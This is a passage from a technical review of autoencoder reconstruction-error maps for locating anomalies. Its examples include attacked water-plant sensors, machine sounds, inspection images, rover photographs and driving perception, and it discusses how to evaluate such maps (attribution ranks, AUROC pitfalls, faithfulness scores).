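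Fung and colleagues also tried eight attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributes to a model's output. A saliency map, for example, uses the derivative of the error with respect to each input. SHAP and LEMNA change parts of the input many times and analyse how the output responds. Each method's score was the attacked channel's rank divided by the number of channels, so lower is better and a random order would average about 0.5. For the convolutional network at the time of the alarm, the average score was 0.187 for raw error, 0.224 for SHAP, 0.246 for LEMNA and 0.257 for saliency maps.

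The ranking of the methods changed when they were applied at the start of the attack instead of at the alarm. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down part of the plant, and the GRU raised its alarm more than 100 seconds later. By then, many other channels had changed in response. When the 50-step input window started exactly with the attack, LEMNA's average improved from 0.246 to 0.112 (lower is better), while raw error improved only to 0.164. Operators don't know the start time during a real attack, so this approach is mainly useful for investigating recordings afterwards. A weighted combination of raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA did best overall, including when it used only the time of the alarm.

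Raw error was also much better at finding attacked sensors than attacked actuators. With the window at the start of the attack, the convolutional network's raw error gave attacked sensors an average rank of 0.162, compared with above 0.3 for attacked actuators. An open valve may be normal in itself, and the error then appears in the flow and level readings it affects.

Seven people who work with industrial control systems rated lists of suspect channels from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"). Lists about as unreliable as a raw-error ranking scored between 1.3 and 2.1. Lists about as reliable as the combined method scored between 2.0 and 3.1, with the longest list rated highest. Seven people are too few to settle the matter, but they evidently thought that an error map's usefulness depends on its accuracy.

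*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) includes autoencoders among the methods it evaluates. It counts a diagnosis as correct if at least one true cause is among the top three channels.

| Method | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings, no model | 31% | 50% |
| PCA | 49% | 50% |
| One autoencoder for all channels | 60% | 44% |
| A separate autoencoder for each channel | 63% | 54% |

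On SWaT, the autoencoder's success rate was nearly double that of the raw readings. On WADI, it was slightly lower than that of the raw readings, but WADI has so few attacks that the difference amounts to about one attack. Separate autoencoders can't spread errors between channels, which may be why they did best. However, they can't detect a mismatch between two speeds that are each plausible, so they would miss the attack on the two-speed system.

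### Symptoms and causes

Even a perfect ranking of abnormal channels would not always reveal the cause. *Correlation-aware Spatial-Temporal Graph Learning for Multivariate Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that an abnormal channel may be only a symptom, with its cause in a closely related channel. For example, if a leak lowers the level in a tank, the level sensor's readings have a high reconstruction error even though the sensor works correctly.

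An operator needs outside knowledge to get from the symptom to the cause. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) ranks the sensors by error and finds the affected subsystem with a look-up table, which supplies the engineering knowledge that the autoencoder does not. The cooling data came without a record of the true faults, so it is hard to check whether the method found the right one.

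Like the overall score, the map also can't separate an attack from an accident that produces the same reading.

### Marking a fault in a recording

Papers often present error maps without scoring them. *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals* (2026), for example, uses a few images to show that abnormal vibrations leave structured errors while normal ones leave only minor, unstructured errors. To test a map properly, someone must mark where the fault is.

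*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) compares error maps with five other kinds of explanation on 46 ten-second recordings of an industrial wood planer, in which boards broke, got stuck or were uneven. A plain autoencoder and one trained to fill in masked patches each reconstructed the recordings' spectrograms, which are images with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

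For the plain autoencoder, the error map matched the marked times best, with an F-score of 0.55. Masked training raised the best F-score to 0.63, but with a saliency map instead of an error map. Both scores use whichever of several thresholds worked best on the same recordings. Elrashid and colleagues also left out recordings in which the fault was hard to hear, so the maps would probably do worse in a working mill. Masked training lowered the average AUROC from 0.885 to 0.864, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs.

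Their second test measures faithfulness, meaning whether the marked parts really matter to the detector. It replaces those parts with their reconstructions and computes

F = 1 − (error after replacement) / (error before replacement)

The masked autoencoder's error map did best when it marked only the few most anomalous parts. But the test is biased towards error maps. If the reconstruction stays the same, every replaced part has zero error afterwards, so F is the marked parts' share of the original total error. An error map marks the parts with the most error, so no other map that marks the same amount can score higher. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) avoids this circularity by removing frequency bands from machine sounds and measuring how the anomaly score changes.

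An anomalous input can still produce a blank error map. In *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), error maps of sounds inside electric cars clearly showed whining and wind noise but showed nothing distinct for modulation faults, which the model also separated poorly from healthy sounds. The non-digits that Bouman and Heskes found would also leave an almost blank map, because the autoencoder reconstructed them so well.

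### Pixels on an inspection line

Industrial inspection suits error maps better than driving does. A fixed camera photographs each product from the same position, so the builder can measure the usual error at every pixel and flag only pixels whose error exceeds it. This removes the bright outlines that appear when an autoencoder blurs the edges of a normal product. The method doesn't work as well for a camera on a car, because the edges move from frame to frame.

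Pixel-level AUROC can still make such a map look better than it is. Suppose a scratch covers 1,000 pixels of a one-million-pixel image, and every scratch pixel has a higher error than 97% of the normal pixels and a lower error than the rest. The AUROC is 0.97, yet about 30,000 normal pixels are brighter on the map than the scratch. An inspector who started with the brightest spots would look in the wrong places. At a threshold that catches the whole scratch, the overlap between the flagged and damaged areas would be only about 3% of their combined area.

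Even an error map that highlights the right place doesn't show what the defect is. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) analysed PatchCore, a detector designed for inspection images, with a sparse autoencoder. This kind of autoencoder describes each input using a few active features, which people can then try to name. The part of PatchCore's signal that these features could reconstruct had an AUROC of 0.837, while the leftover error alone had 0.870, almost the same as the full detector's 0.872. The features therefore left out much of the evidence for an anomaly, so naming them could explain only part of an alarm.

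### Images from planetary rovers

Scientists use novelty detection to decide which rover images to send to Earth or examine first. Stefanuk and Skonieczny trained their models on small crops of images from the Curiosity rover on Mars. The novelties included meteorites, mineral veins, drill holes and broken rocks. A VAE had an AUROC of 0.70, a convolutional autoencoder 0.68 and PCA 0.59. The Reed–Xiaoli detector, which does not use an autoencoder, reached 0.72 in the earlier comparison, but its AUROC ranged from 0.22 for veins to 0.97 for meteorites.

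These figures measure how well the method detects that a crop contains something new, not how well the error map locates it. Stefanuk and Skonieczny show error maps but don't score them against the positions of the novelties, so the maps' only established advantage in visualisation is convenience.

Their maps also show that more error doesn't mean better detection. On images of Moon-like terrain, one autoencoder had a code of 768 numbers and another had 32. The shorter code gave blurrier reconstructions and brighter error maps, but the AUROCs were nearly the same, at 0.58 and 0.60 respectively. Much of the extra brightness probably came from ordinary detail that the shorter code had left out.

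For these landscapes, the researchers scored regions instead of whole images. A separate program proposed regions with distinctive edges and textures, and a clustering step reduced them to 16 per image. The system resized each region to 64 by 64 pixels and scored it. Cowing's March 2026 report, *Novelty Detection In Rover-based Planetary Surface Images Using Autoencoders*, presents this method again but adds no results to the 2022 study.

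Scoring regions instead of whole images reduces dilution. A 20-by-20-pixel rock fills only 0.4% of a 248-by-441-pixel landscape, but 25% of a 40-by-40-pixel region. Scoring regions also gives scientists a short list of places to inspect. However, the autoencoder can't flag anything outside the proposed regions. The system discarded regions below the 90th percentile in size, so it may have removed small novelties before scoring them. The AUROCs for regions chosen this way, 0.58 and 0.60, are not far above chance.

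### Whether the perception model is affected

An error map doesn't depend on the perception model, so it can be bright over harmless snow and almost dark for a perturbation that changes the model's label. Chen and colleagues reconstructed saliency maps, which do depend on the steering network, but an error in reconstructing these maps shows only that the network's attention is unusual.

A builder could directly test how a high-error region affects the perception model's output by replacing the region with its reconstruction and running the model again. This would apply the output comparison of Kühne and colleagues to one region at a time. The region hardly matters if the steering angle changes from 3 to 3.1 degrees, but matters a great deal if it changes from 3 to −6 degrees. The test doesn't show which angle is right, because the autoencoder may have removed a false lane marking or erased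 a pedestrian.
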